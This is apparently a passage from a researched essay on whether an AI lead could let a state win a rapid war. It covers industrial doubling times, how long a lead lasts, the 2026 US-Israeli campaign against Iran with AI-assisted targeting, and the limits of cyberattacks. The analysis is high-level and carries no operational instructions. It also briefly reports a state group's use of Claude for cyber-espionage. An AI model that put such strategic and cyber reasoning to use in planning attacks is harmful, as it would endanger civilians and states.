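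Making the weapons is harder to speed up, and optimists rely on robots that build robot factories. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast a fully automated economy could grow, using US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Today the number of workers limits production, so building twice as many factories would be pointless. If robots did the work, factories could make the robots, machines and materials for more factories. Binder calculates that even without superintelligence or new technology, such an economy could double its physical output about once a year using 2017 production methods, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If it reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

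Davidson and MacAskill of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, consider even faster growth in *When will AI transform the physical world?* They describe three phases: AI directs human labour, then robots reproduce their own industry without people, and finally factories build things atom by atom. They discuss the case for an economy that eventually doubles every week.

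A state could win a war without transforming its whole economy if it gave its first robots and best factories to the army and made cheap weapons in enormous numbers. Drones suit this approach because they use common parts. Denain and Rivière note that production of FPV drones, small drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, started in artisan workshops and grew to more than 2 million a year. Interceptors, which shoot down incoming missiles and aircraft, need more specialised parts, but an automated industry could in principle make those too.

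Binder's own account of the first few years weakens the case for a quick war. If AGI arrived today, he expects economic output to take several years to double, because robots and the machine tools for making them are scarce. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then only two to double again. Robot production would reach tens of millions a year within a few years. This growth would be extraordinary, but a state with a lead of only a few months would lose it before production had grown much.

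### How large an advantage a head start gives

Suppose two states have equal factories and each can double its weapons output every D months once it has the necessary AI. One state gets that AI L months before the other. Its advantage in output grows until the rival catches up in AI, and then stays constant at:

2^(L/D)

If the leader starts with a fraction s of the rival's factory capacity, the advantage is s × 2^(L/D). The table shows the leader's output as a multiple of the rival's when the rival gets the same AI.

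| Lead and starting factories | Output doubles every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months, equal factories | 4 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 12 months, equal factories | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| 24 months, equal factories | 256 | 16 | 4 |
| 6 months, a quarter of the rival's factories | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 12 months, a quarter of the rival's factories | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 24 months, a quarter of the rival's factories | 64 | 4 | 1 |

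In the bottom-right entry, a state that is two years ahead in AI but has a quarter of its rival's factories has only just drawn level, because its output doubles once a year. Making up a fourfold disadvantage in factories takes two doublings. Making up a tenfold disadvantage takes about 3.3, which means 10 months if output doubles every three months and 40 months if it doubles every year.

Armies fight with the weapons they have accumulated, and a leader's advantage in accumulated weapons grows more slowly than its advantage in production rate. With the 24-month lead, equal factories and yearly doubling, the leader ends up producing four times as fast as its rival but has built only a little more than twice as many weapons over the two years. With a 12-month lead, a quarter of the rival's factories and six-month doubling, the leader matches its rival's rate of production by the end of the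 year but has built only about half as many weapons. Older stockpiles could change the comparison further.

Construction delays can let the country that gets advanced AI second open its factories first. Suppose the United States has a 12-month lead and immediately starts building factories, which take 24 months to finish. China gets the same AI in month 12, builds its factories in nine months and opens them in month 21, three months before the Americans. If the Americans instead refit car plants in 10 months, they keep an 11-month head start. A government that wanted to exploit a short lead would therefore want suitable factories in place before it had the AI.

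How quickly output doubles matters more than anything else in the table. Denain and Rivière's figures imply that during the Second World War, American fighter production doubled about every eight months and tank production about every five and a half. The United States achieved this by converting a huge peacetime industry to arms. Its synthetic rubber industry also grew very fast, but took four years to build from almost nothing. Denain and Rivière think a similar surge in demand could cut the doubling time for drones today from 33 months to between 10 and 16. The 12-month column therefore has the most evidence behind it and the 6-month column has wartime precedents, while the 3-month column depends on AI-run industry that does not yet exist.

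Aschenbrenner writes of billions of drones. The world made about 16 million in 2025, so output would have to double about six times to reach a billion a year. That would take six years if output doubled every year, or 18 months if it doubled every three months. Denain and Rivière think the world could plausibly be making 300 to 500 million a year within three years of a surge in demand, but that a billion would be hard.

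### Who can make drones now

The country with the best AI does not have the most drone factories. President Zelensky said in October 2024 that Ukraine could make 4 million drones a year. President Putin said in April 2025 that Russia had made more than 1.5 million in the previous year. In late 2025 the US Army was acquiring about 50,000 a year, although the Army secretary wanted to buy at least a million over the next two to three years. China publishes no comparable military figure, but its companies dominate the civilian market and supply many of the parts in both Ukrainian and Russian drones. If Chinese companies make two-thirds of the world's drones, they produce more than 10 million a year.

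These figures mix capacity, production and purchases, and they cover drones as different as small camera drones and long-range attack drones, so they support only a rough ranking. Taken at face value, the American army's purchases were about a thirtieth of Russian production, a gap that would take nearly five doublings to close. The United States could close it faster by converting its car, aircraft and electronics plants to military production, as it did in the 1940s, and allies could contribute theirs. But China could convert its own plants too, and it has more of them. Davidson and MacAskill raise the possibility that an authoritarian state could achieve industrial dominance even after losing the race to AGI.

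An American lead in AI would therefore be more dangerous to China, at least at first, if the United States applied it to software, intelligence and the advanced weapons it already owns. A contest in cheap drones would favor China. If China took the lead in AI, it would have that advantage as well as its advantage in drones.

### How long the lead would last

The strongest public models in December 2026 are American, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. These estimates compare only released models, so the true lead could be longer if an American company is holding back something much better, or shorter if a Chinese company is.

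At the current rate measured by METR, a seven-month lead is about two doublings of the time horizon, so the leader's systems could complete software tasks about four times as long as the rival's could. Faster progress widens this gap in capability, but if the rival follows the same path seven months later, the leader still has only seven months in which to build factories. Its lead in time grows only if it has something the rival cannot get, such as enough chips to run the AI researchers.

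A rival can also skip some of the work of catching up, most directly by stealing the model. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a five-level security scale whose top level can withstand the most determined efforts of a well-resourced state. AI companies generally rate at level two or three, and a few months of quick fixes would be very unlikely to get them to four or five. A thief who takes the model's weights, the numbers set by training, can run the model without repeating the training, but still needs the chips and the skill to use it.

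Rivals can also catch up in less dramatic ways. A company can train its own model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation, using only ordinary paid access. Published research helps them too. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1, an early "reasoning" model. Merely announcing it, with a graph showing that it did better when it had more computing time to think, made similar systems much easier to build, and the Chinese company DeepSeek soon produced one. When a developer releases an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, every state with enough chips can use it the same day.

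Meanwhile, once AI reaches a new level of performance, the cost of matching it falls quickly. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill has been falling by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In a shorter version, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) compare this to a $50,000 car selling for $296 two years later. They give the example of an exam in PhD-level science, on which a score of 75 percent cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, the same score cost 0.04 cents a question.

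If the price of AI work of a given standard falls 13-fold a year, then about eleven months from now a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing budget could buy as much work of today's standard as the leader can buy today. The leader benefits from the same fall in prices, so the rival would only reach the leader's old position. But a defender may not need the newest AI. If last year's model can find the flaws in a power grid's software, the defender can use it cheaply to help fix them.

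The main American attempt to slow rivals down has been to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. A developer needs these chips both to train a model and to run many copies of it. A state that stole a model but had a tenth of the leader's chips could run only about a tenth as many artificial engineers. So the controls probably do more to limit how much AI China can run than to keep it from learning how the best models work. Epoch AI's research, which Stewart (2026) summarises in *The Epoch Brief*, finds China more exposed than the United States to disruption of the chip supply. Stewart also mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved about $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. The controls also encourage China to build its own chip industry, which would make them less effective over time.

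A lead of about seven months is long enough to write new software for existing weapons, search an enemy's networks for weaknesses and plan a campaign. In China it might be just long enough to open a first wave of new factories, but not to build up stockpiles. In the United States it would end before most new factories had opened. Unless the lead grows, a rapid conquest would have to rely mainly on existing forces.

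### Whether a small lead would be enough

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first to a particular level of AI would let a state dominate its rivals. They imagine AI progress as a series of capability levels, where a state at level 30 might overwhelm one at level 15 even if no single step, such as from 29 to 30, gives that much power. Military strength also depends on having many important weapons, and robotics has advanced more slowly than software. Catching up is often easier than pushing ahead, since the follower can learn from the leader's models. A follower that foresaw the danger could also sabotage the leader's data centres.

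Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument works well if progress is gradual, but the intelligence explosion Aschenbrenner describes could take the leading state through fifteen levels in the time one level takes now. They accept that this could produce a big gap in capability, but reply that a state rushing through an intelligence explosion would be more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no government would hold the advantage. That is a good reason for a government not to race, but it is less reassuring to a neighbour, since a leading state that wrongly believed its AI was under control might attack anyway.

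Much therefore depends on whether superior AI can make up for a shortage of equipment. An AI that found a way to switch off an enemy's air defences would make a modest air force far more effective. If it could only make drones 20 percent better, a rival with more factories could offset the advantage, or more than offset it, by building more drones. Past wars include examples of both kinds of advantage, and no one has yet seen what a superintelligence would come up with.

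### When a temporary lead becomes permanent

A leader might avoid this whole race against the clock if its economic lead kept growing by itself. Tom Davidson examines this possibility in the Forethought analysis. Under ordinary exponential growth, two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. Once output can buy more robotic labour, which produces more output, growth itself may speed up. Davidson illustrates this with an equation for an economy's output Y after time t, where Y₀ is its starting size and k a constant:

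Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

In this model, a bigger economy grows faster. Say one country starts with 60 percent of world output and another with 40, and the larger economy initially grows by 10 percent a year. It starts at 1.5 times the size of the smaller one and reaches 2 times after five years, 3.5 times after eight and 6 times after nine. The gap changes little for years and then widens very quickly. Taken literally, the equation has the larger economy reach infinite size in year ten, so something must eventually slow its growth.

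Trade complicates this because the United States produces only about a quarter of world output. If all other countries traded among themselves, their combined economy would be larger and would grow faster. A country or group of allies would therefore need more than half of world output to pull away. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could plausibly raise the United States' share above half, and notes that the United States and its allies together already exceed that.

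Davidson finds the spread of technology a much stronger objection. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, and American AI companies would have a strong incentive to sell their services abroad. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so an American AI might tell German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories. The leader could prevent this only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its own companies from making profitable sales. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world if it made that effort, but is unsure whether it would do so.

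Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, puts these competing forces into a single model. A leader gets a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months in technology, in how widely it uses AI and in hardware. The model then follows both economies for 20 years. If better technology leads to wider use, and wider use generates data that improves the technology, the leader can pull away even without an intelligence explosion. When hardware is plentiful, this happens if:

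βρ > λₓλ_z

Here β is how strongly wider use improves the technology, and ρ is how strongly better technology widens use. The other two terms are the rates at which the gaps in technology and in use would close on their own. If each gap would close at 20 percent a year, the right side is 0.04, so it is enough for β and ρ each to exceed 0.2. When hardware is scarce, the leader can still pull away by spending its extra income on more hardware than the follower can afford.

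Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions. The follower caught up with the leader in about 20 percent of them. The length of the head start barely changed this share, but a longer one mainly widened the eventual gap. When investment could adjust quickly, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 46 percent of runs with a 3-month head start and 62 percent with a 24-month head start. An intelligence explosion occurred in 96 percent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap.

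These percentages depend on the inputs Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities that anything will happen. Sytsma drew the rate at which a technology gap grows or closes evenly from a range between −0.30 and 0.50. The model counts any positive value as an intelligence explosion, so about five-eighths of the runs contained one from the start. If a sceptic chose a lower range, followers would catch up much more often. The more useful result is that a small difference in these feedbacks can matter more than a large difference in the initial lead.

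The simulations also suggest that economic dominance would come slowly compared with a rapid conquest. The hundredfold gap took about ten years on average in runs with an intelligence explosion, and longer in the others. During that time the leader would gain by waiting, while the follower would want to act early. Once the leader's income was five times the follower's, the strongest restrictions on the leader's technology and hardware prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 percent of runs with one. Sytsma does not claim that a state this rich could force others to obey, which would also depend on deterrence and governments' choices.

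## The opening blow: fast targeting, killing leaders and cyberattack

A state that has to attack mostly with its existing forces needs to achieve a great deal in the first few hours. In the opening blow, it tries to break the enemy's command and control, causing the paralysis that a blitzkrieg relies on. An armoured brigade without orders may stay in its barracks. If it moves anyway, it may not know where the enemy is, and supply units may not know where to send its fuel. The attacker can cause this confusion by bombing headquarters and radars, killing the people who give orders, or disabling the computers and communications that carry them.

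The result depends heavily on what units do when their orders stop. If they wait, the attacker can defeat them one at a time, but if they already have instructions to keep fighting, the attacker still has to find and destroy them. Paralysis also wears off as the defender appoints new leaders and repairs its networks.

### From sensor data to an approved strike

"Kill chain" is the military term for the steps from detecting a target to checking whether a strike hit it. Suppose a missile launcher drives out of a tunnel and a drone records it along with thousands of other vehicles. Analysts have to pick it out, compare it with radio intercepts and earlier pictures, work out its exact position, and decide whether it matters more than their other targets. Planners choose a weapon and an aircraft. An officer, usually with legal advice, considers which civilians are nearby and approves or refuses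 the strike. The aircraft then has to get there before the launcher moves, and afterwards someone has to check whether it hit.

AI mainly speeds up the steps that involve handling information. The main American tool, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines intelligence from many sources and proposes targets in order of priority. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to officials, it also helps choose the weapons. Anthropic's Claude added a layer of reasoning to Maven during this year's war with Iran, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*.

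AI can greatly reduce the staff and time needed for targeting. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a US Army demonstration in which 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. Admiral Brad Cooper heads US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East. He said in March that AI tools could cut processes that used to take hours, and sometimes days, to seconds. The head of the US Air Force's special operations command said AI had cut the time it takes to get intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

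AI can speed up targeting, but it does not make aircraft fly faster or carry more bombs. If finding a target and planning the strike take ten hours and the flight takes two, an AI that cuts the ten hours to one minute makes the whole process about six times as fast. Even a perfect AI could hardly improve on that, because the flight would still take two hours. An attacker with good AI therefore gains a lot from keeping armed drones overhead, as Israel did over Iran after crippling its air defences.

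Some of the office work has also proved hard to speed up. American planners still prepare daily air missions on a decades-old 72-hour cycle. CSET thinks AI could shorten it, but finds that the main obstacle is getting the necessary data, rather than writing the software. Much of that data sits in individual units' slides and home-made spreadsheets, where no AI tool can reach it.

Speed conflicts most directly with care when people approve targets. Cooper insists that people will always make the final decision on what to shoot. But if a team of 20, each working a 12-hour shift, had to approve 1,000 targets in a day, each target would get about 14 minutes of one person's attention. A commander can add reviewers, losing some of the staff savings, or accept more mistakes.

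### The attack on Iran

The biggest test of these methods so far began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the first two days in a briefing published in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026). Cyber and space units moved first to disrupt Iran's communications and sensors. More than 100 aircraft then took off in a single wave, while ships and ground units fired missiles. American forces concentrated on command posts, naval forces, missile sites and intelligence facilities, and struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Cooper said the attack was nearly twice the scale of the "shock and awe" attack on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026).

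Caine said the attack followed months, and in some cases years, of planning against these 1,000 particular targets, so it does not mean that AI found them in a day. American forces had also spent 30 days moving fighters, tankers and two aircraft carriers into position. The later strikes are better evidence of fast targeting. By 8 April American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets, and LatestLY quotes Caine as saying that more than 4,000 of these had emerged during the fighting, which works out to about 100 a day.

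O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the total reached 13,000 after one month, which is slightly too early. CENTCOM's fact sheets give more than 11,000 on 28 March (*Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days*, 2026) and more than 13,000 on 6 April (*Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet*, 2026). The table also includes Cooper's figure for 11 March and the pace calculated from the totals. All the totals are rounded minimums.

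| Date | Targets struck so far | Average per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March (after 24 hours) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 11 March | 5,500 | 450 |
| 28 March | 11,000 | 320 |
| 6 April | 13,000 | 220 |

The daily pace fell by more than three-quarters. An attacker can work quickly through a prepared list on the first day, but after that it has to find new targets, rearm and rest its crews. It is unclear from the published figures which of these slowed the campaign most, but the first day's pace is a poor guide to what the same force could keep up for a month.

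Faster targeting also leads to more mistakes. On the first day, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians were killed, including 120 children, while Klare puts the toll at over 170. American officials have told reporters that the United States was responsible. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, but press reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

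Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges. If AI simply copies existing procedures, he said, it can speed up such errors. Suppose one target in 200 is wrong. A force that strikes ten targets a day would make one mistake every 20 days on average, and one that strikes 1,000 would make five a day. Besides the deaths, each mistake wastes a weapon and may leave the real target standing.

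### Killing leaders

Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, died in the first minutes of the war. *'Thought they'd never be caught'* (Williams, 2026) recounts a New York Times report that the CIA had tracked him for months and learned that he would meet top officials that Saturday morning. The CIA passed the information to Israel, whose missiles hit the compound two hours and five minutes after its jets took off. The strikes that day also killed the commander of the Revolutionary Guards (the elite branch of Iran's armed forces), the defence minister and Khamenei's military adviser.

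AI helped to find these people. Israel had spent years breaking into Iranian street cameras, payment systems and security databases, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran's leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026). Iran had made this easier by routing its communications, including officials' messages, through central hubs so that the government could cut citizens off. A new AI platform searched the stolen data for clues to where leaders lived and how they moved. Raz Zimmt, an Israeli researcher on Iran, said the data had long been available but impossible to process.

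Luck also helped. Khamenei was above ground in central Tehran, in a compound with bunkers beneath it, even though negotiations had broken off and the United States had finished its largest build-up in the region for two decades. Israeli officials were still amazed by this a month later. Other leaders learned from his death. The clerics choosing his successor had already moved their meeting online when Israel bombed a building where they were due to gather. An Israeli official said the aim had been to stop the meeting rather than to kill them, but they met anyway and soon chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba.

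Axios' *Israel targets Khamenei, top leaders in bid to bring down Iran's regime* (2026) reported on the first day of the strikes that Israel was targeting Iran's entire political and military leadership. The results fell well short of Israel's hopes. By the end of March it counted more than 250 senior officials dead, but many of their replacements were more militant, and Israeli officials themselves described Iran's government as battered but stable.

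Iran's forces kept fighting because they had prepared to lose their commanders. The Revolutionary Guards use what they call a mosaic defence, in which each of the country's 31 provinces has its own headquarters and chain of command. Small Wars Journal (2026) traces it to a plan that General Mohammad Jafari introduced in 2005. The foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said on 1 March that units were isolated and were acting on general instructions given in advance (RFE/RL, *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses*).

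Caine told reporters the next day that Iran could no longer see, coordinate or respond effectively. In the same briefing he said air defences had already intercepted hundreds of Iranian ballistic missiles. Both statements may be roughly true, since a missile crew with a list of targets needs little coordination to fire at a city or an air base.

Isolated units also make mistakes. The Soufan Center (2026) reports that Araghchi blamed autonomous units for strikes on neighbouring Oman. Turkey said it had intercepted an Iranian missile near its border, and Azerbaijan accused Iran of sending drones at one of its airports, though Iran denied both claims. Colin Clarke, who directs the Soufan Center, told RFE/RL that scattered units are harder to find and destroy but cannot concentrate enough force to have much effect. This weakness would matter more against an invading army than it did against bombers.

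Earlier attacks on leaders had mixed results. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 opened with a strike on a farm where Saddam Hussein was supposed to be staying, but he was not there. In September 2024 Israel blew up thousands of pagers and radios belonging to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, and killed its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, ten days later. Hezbollah accepted a ceasefire that November without the Gaza truce it had demanded. By then Israel had wrecked much of the group's leadership and communications and had sent troops into southern Lebanon. Hezbollah was also far smaller than a state.

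### Why the blow did not end the war

President Trump began the war with aims ranging from destroying Iran's ballistic missile capabilities to ensuring that it could never have a nuclear weapon (Sullivan, *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*, 2026). The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June meant to end the fighting, but the fighting resumed. In July Cooper recommended a halt to the bombing because most of the targets were gone. O'Connor presents this as the United States running out of targets in Iran. According to Ynet's *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026), which relays a report by Axios, the exhausted list covered only a two-week campaign around the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet of the Persian Gulf, and a fifth of the targets from the original operation remained.

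American forces were also running short of interceptors, and Caine privately warned that the shortage could make it harder to protect troops and allies. In November American intelligence agencies estimated, with low confidence, that Iran still had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026). So American forces were using up interceptors against missiles that the opening blow had not destroyed.

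On 26 November, O'Connor found no conclusive victory in sight. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reports that the two sides were still exchanging strikes in early December, though less intensely than at the start. Peace talks had stalled, the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports, and Iran claimed control of the Strait of Hormuz.

People judge the campaign differently because they disagree about its purpose. Cooper says the United States achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to threaten its neighbours. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, considers it another failure of strategic air power, even with the help of AI. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. Cooper may well be right about the damage, but Iran's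 government has survived, chosen a new leader and kept firing for nine months, so it has not lost control of the country.

Iran was a favourable target in many ways. The attackers chose the moment, had watched its leaders for much of the previous year, won local control of the air within three days and faced no nuclear weapons. They still did not stop Iran's retaliation or bring down its government. This is fairly strong evidence that the AI-assisted targeting of 2026, combined with bombing, is not enough to paralyse a large state that has prepared for the loss of its leaders. China or Russia would have more targets to strike and better means of retaliating.

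The war is much weaker evidence about a full attempt at conquest. No army invaded after the bombing, so we don't know whether the provincial commands could have stopped an invasion in the first confused days. The AI also only assisted ordinary staffs and air forces. A superintelligence that could track every launcher from the moment it left its tunnel might have prevented most of the retaliation, if the attacker had enough weapons within range. And because the defender had no nuclear weapons, the war cannot show whether an attacker could stop a nuclear-armed state from using them.

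### Disabling a whole military by cyberattack

A cyberattack could in principle reach every headquarters at once, with no flight time. For this reason, Aschenbrenner thinks superhuman hacking might shut down a less advanced military, and Mitre worries about a "splendid first cyber strike". Weisiger doubts most claims about wonder weapons, but even he thinks cyberattack is where AGI could most plausibly outperform people by a wide margin.

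AI is already useful to hackers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, although only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Models have become much more capable since then. AI is well suited to looking for software flaws because a program can often check whether a suspected flaw is real.

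An enemy's command network is a harder target, since the attacker may have no accurate copy to practise on. No AI is publicly known to have disabled one. Nextgov's *How Cyber Command contributed to Operation Epic Fury against Iran* (2026) reports Caine's claim that cyber and space operations disrupted communications across the region during the Iran war. But bombs and missiles were hitting the same command system, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the disruption hacking caused. Hacking's role in locating people for Israel to bomb is better documented.

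The war in Ukraine provides the longest record of cyberattacks by a major power in wartime. About an hour before its invasion in February 2022, Russia attacked a satellite internet service that the Ukrainian military used, disabling tens of thousands of modems across Europe. Ukrainian forces had other ways to communicate, and the first terminals for the Starlink satellite network arrived within days. In December 2023, an attack on Ukraine's largest mobile operator cut off about 24 million customers, but the company restored service within about a week and the army kept fighting. Weisiger notes that cyberattacks have never disabled an entire society, even in this war, where Russia has had every reason to use its full cyber capabilities.

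He expects the same limits to apply to AGI, because states already keep many critical systems physically separate from outside networks, and no AI, however capable, can send commands over a connection that does not exist. This protection is imperfect. Stuxnet, the malicious code that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010, got into a plant that had no internet connection. Isolation also depends on people following the rules. When Iran restricted its guards' use of mobile phones, Israel's intelligence gathering suffered only for a while, because the guards checked their phones as soon as their shifts ended. Isolation also makes a system less useful to its owner. A missile battery that is off the network is protected from hackers, but its commanders cannot easily send it new targets, so the attacker still achieves part of its aim.

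Those who expect more from AI reply that what human hackers have done is a weak guide to what a much stronger AI could do. Skilled hackers are scarce, and each military system needs separate study, so even Russia could prepare only a limited number of attacks. A state with a large lead in AI could put thousands of copies of an expert-level AI to work on every system at once. A small improvement in the success rate against each target can then greatly raise the chance of disabling them all. Suppose an attacker has an independent 90 percent chance of disabling each of 31 provincial headquarters. It would disable all of them only about 4 percent of the time, and on average three would survive. If the chance for each rose to 99 percent, it would disable all 31 about 73 percent of the time.

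The chances of silencing each headquarters would not be independent. If they all ran the same software, one flaw might give the attacker access to all of them, though hacking could not silence a headquarters that relied on couriers and paper orders. The defender can also use AI to find and repair its own flaws, but it has to install the repairs on old equipment across a whole country, while the attacker needs only one missed flaw in each system.

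The Ukrainian record is good evidence about attackers roughly as capable as today's, but it offers little reassurance about a superintelligence. Weisiger's argument from isolation holds up better because it depends on how the defender has built its systems, not on how clever the attacker is. A state that has connected all its systems would be in much more danger than one that has kept radios, paper maps and officers who can act without orders.

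### Using the time a cyberattack gains

Cyber damage is usually temporary because the equipment and the people survive it. Technicians can reload clean software, switch to spare machines or send orders another way. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine, and engineers restored it within about six hours, largely by driving to the substations and switching it back on by hand. An attack also reveals the weakness it used, which the defender can then fix. Some attacks do physical damage. Stuxnet broke centrifuges in Iran, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium.

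A much better AI might make an outage last longer by breaking in again whenever the defender reconnected, but this would only hold the defender's forces in place. To remove them before the networks come back, the attacker has to destroy them, capture them or occupy the ground they stand on.

The Iran campaign shows how little time that might be. American forces had struck a little over 2,000 targets by 5 March, so at their pace more than four-fifths of the eventual 13,000 targets would still have been untouched when a two-day outage ended. To do better, an attacker would need many more weapons in place beforehand, which the victim might notice, or troops close enough to reach the main command centres within hours. Russia had troops that close in 2022 and timed its satellite attack almost perfectly, but a month later its columns were still stuck outside Kyiv.

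## Taking territory quickly

Even if surprise or a cyberattack confuses the defenders, the attacker has to get its forces past them and hold the ground it reaches. On land, the fastest known way to do this against a large army is a breakthrough, in which the attacker concentrates most of its strength against a short stretch of the front, pierces the line there, and sends fast units deep into the rear before the defender can move troops to stop them. These units cut roads, overrun headquarters and capture fuel, so the divisions holding the rest of the line lose their orders and supplies.

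Suppose two armies of 30 divisions face each other along 300 km, and the defender spreads its divisions evenly. The attacker leaves 15 divisions to guard 270 km and puts the other 15 opposite the remaining 30 km, where they outnumber the defender's three divisions five to one. Attackers moving 40 km a day can get 160 km behind the front before they meet reserves if the defender needs four days to recognise the main attack and bring those reserves up, but only 40 km if it needs one day.

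The attacker also becomes more vulnerable as it advances. Jennings (2024), in *Maneuver and Breakthrough in 1940 France*, points out that a deep, narrow advance lengthens both the attacker's supply line and the flanks that the defender can attack. Jennings, a US Army officer, thinks the attackers may have to carry most of their own fuel and ammunition. They also have to cross rivers under fire and mislead the defender about where the main attack will come.

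### France in 1940

When Germany attacked in the west on 10 May 1940, it had about 2,400 tanks against more than 3,300 French ones, and roughly half as many guns as the Allies. One army group advanced into the Netherlands and Belgium, where the Allies expected the main attack, and the best French and British divisions hurried north to meet it. Another army group took most of Germany's better tanks through the Ardennes, a hilly forest further south.

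French planners had assumed that a German force would need two weeks to get through the Ardennes to the river Meuse. After an exercise in 1938, the French general André-Gaston Prételat estimated that it would take 60 hours, and the Germans took 57. The advance was a gamble because their vehicles jammed the few forest roads in a queue nearly 250 km long, where Allied bombers could have attacked them. French pilots reported the columns, but their commanders did not believe that this was the main attack.

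At Sedan, on the Meuse, General Heinz Guderian had about 60,000 men and 771 tanks against about 20,000 French soldiers with 300 tanks. Much of his artillery was still stuck in traffic, so the German air force bombed the French positions for eight hours on 13 May. The bombs caused only 56 casualties and destroyed no bunkers with a direct hit. But they cut the telephone cables, most of which lay in the open, and many French gunners abandoned their posts. That evening a false report of German tanks near the village of Bulson sent much of the French division fleeing. The first German tank crossed the river about twelve hours later.

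The crossing nearly failed in places. French shells destroyed 81 of one German division's 96 rubber boats, and the division got across largely because eleven soldiers knocked out seven bunkers on their own initiative.

The French were then too slow to exploit the Germans' weakness. By 8 p.m. on 13 May, General Lafontaine, whose division held Sedan, had a plan for a counterattack, but he waited for permission and did not issue orders until 5 a.m. His tanks reached the ridge at Bulson that morning a few minutes after the Germans. General Flavigny, who led a stronger force, had orders to form a defensive line and to attack towards Sedan as soon as possible, which *The war in the West, 1939–1940* (2015) calls self-contradictory.

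Guderian's superiors wanted him to wait for the infantry, but he called his advance a "reconnaissance in force" and kept going. His tanks reached the Channel on 20 May, cutting off the Allied armies in Belgium. France signed an armistice on 22 June.

In *The Blitzkrieg Legend* (2013), originally the official German history of the 1940 campaign in France, Frieser argues that the German victory was not inevitable and that both sides had sound plans. Some historians go further and call the campaign a mixture of gambling, coincidence and the initiative of a few tank commanders. A reviewer in Quarterly Review's *victory in the west 1940 accident or design* objects that it was not simply a reckless gamble, because the breakout developed much as Erich von Manstein, who devised the plan, had intended. Manstein's plan was good, but it needed French commanders to react slowly, which nobody in Berlin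 could guarantee. Weisiger notes that if the French commanders had understood the plan sooner and sent troops to the Ardennes, they could have encircled the German force.

AI could shorten such delays for both sides. It could have drafted Lafontaine's orders in minutes, though it could not have made him willing to act without permission. Today's satellites and drones would also very likely spot 41,000 vehicles in a traffic jam. An attacker hoping to repeat 1940 would therefore have to blind or mislead the defender's sensors as well as outrun its troops.

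### Two readings of the Gulf War

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner credits superior technology for the one-sided result of the 1991 Gulf War. In *Victory Misunderstood*, the political scientist Stephen Biddle (1996) argues that technology produced such a result only in combination with Iraqi mistakes. He set out to explain why the American-led coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000, a rate less than a tenth of Israel's in the 1967 war and less than a twentieth of Germany's in Poland and France.

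About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the coalition's bombing, and Biddle estimates that at least 600 of them belonged to units that fought back. By comparison, the whole German army in Normandy had fewer than 500 tanks in July 1944.

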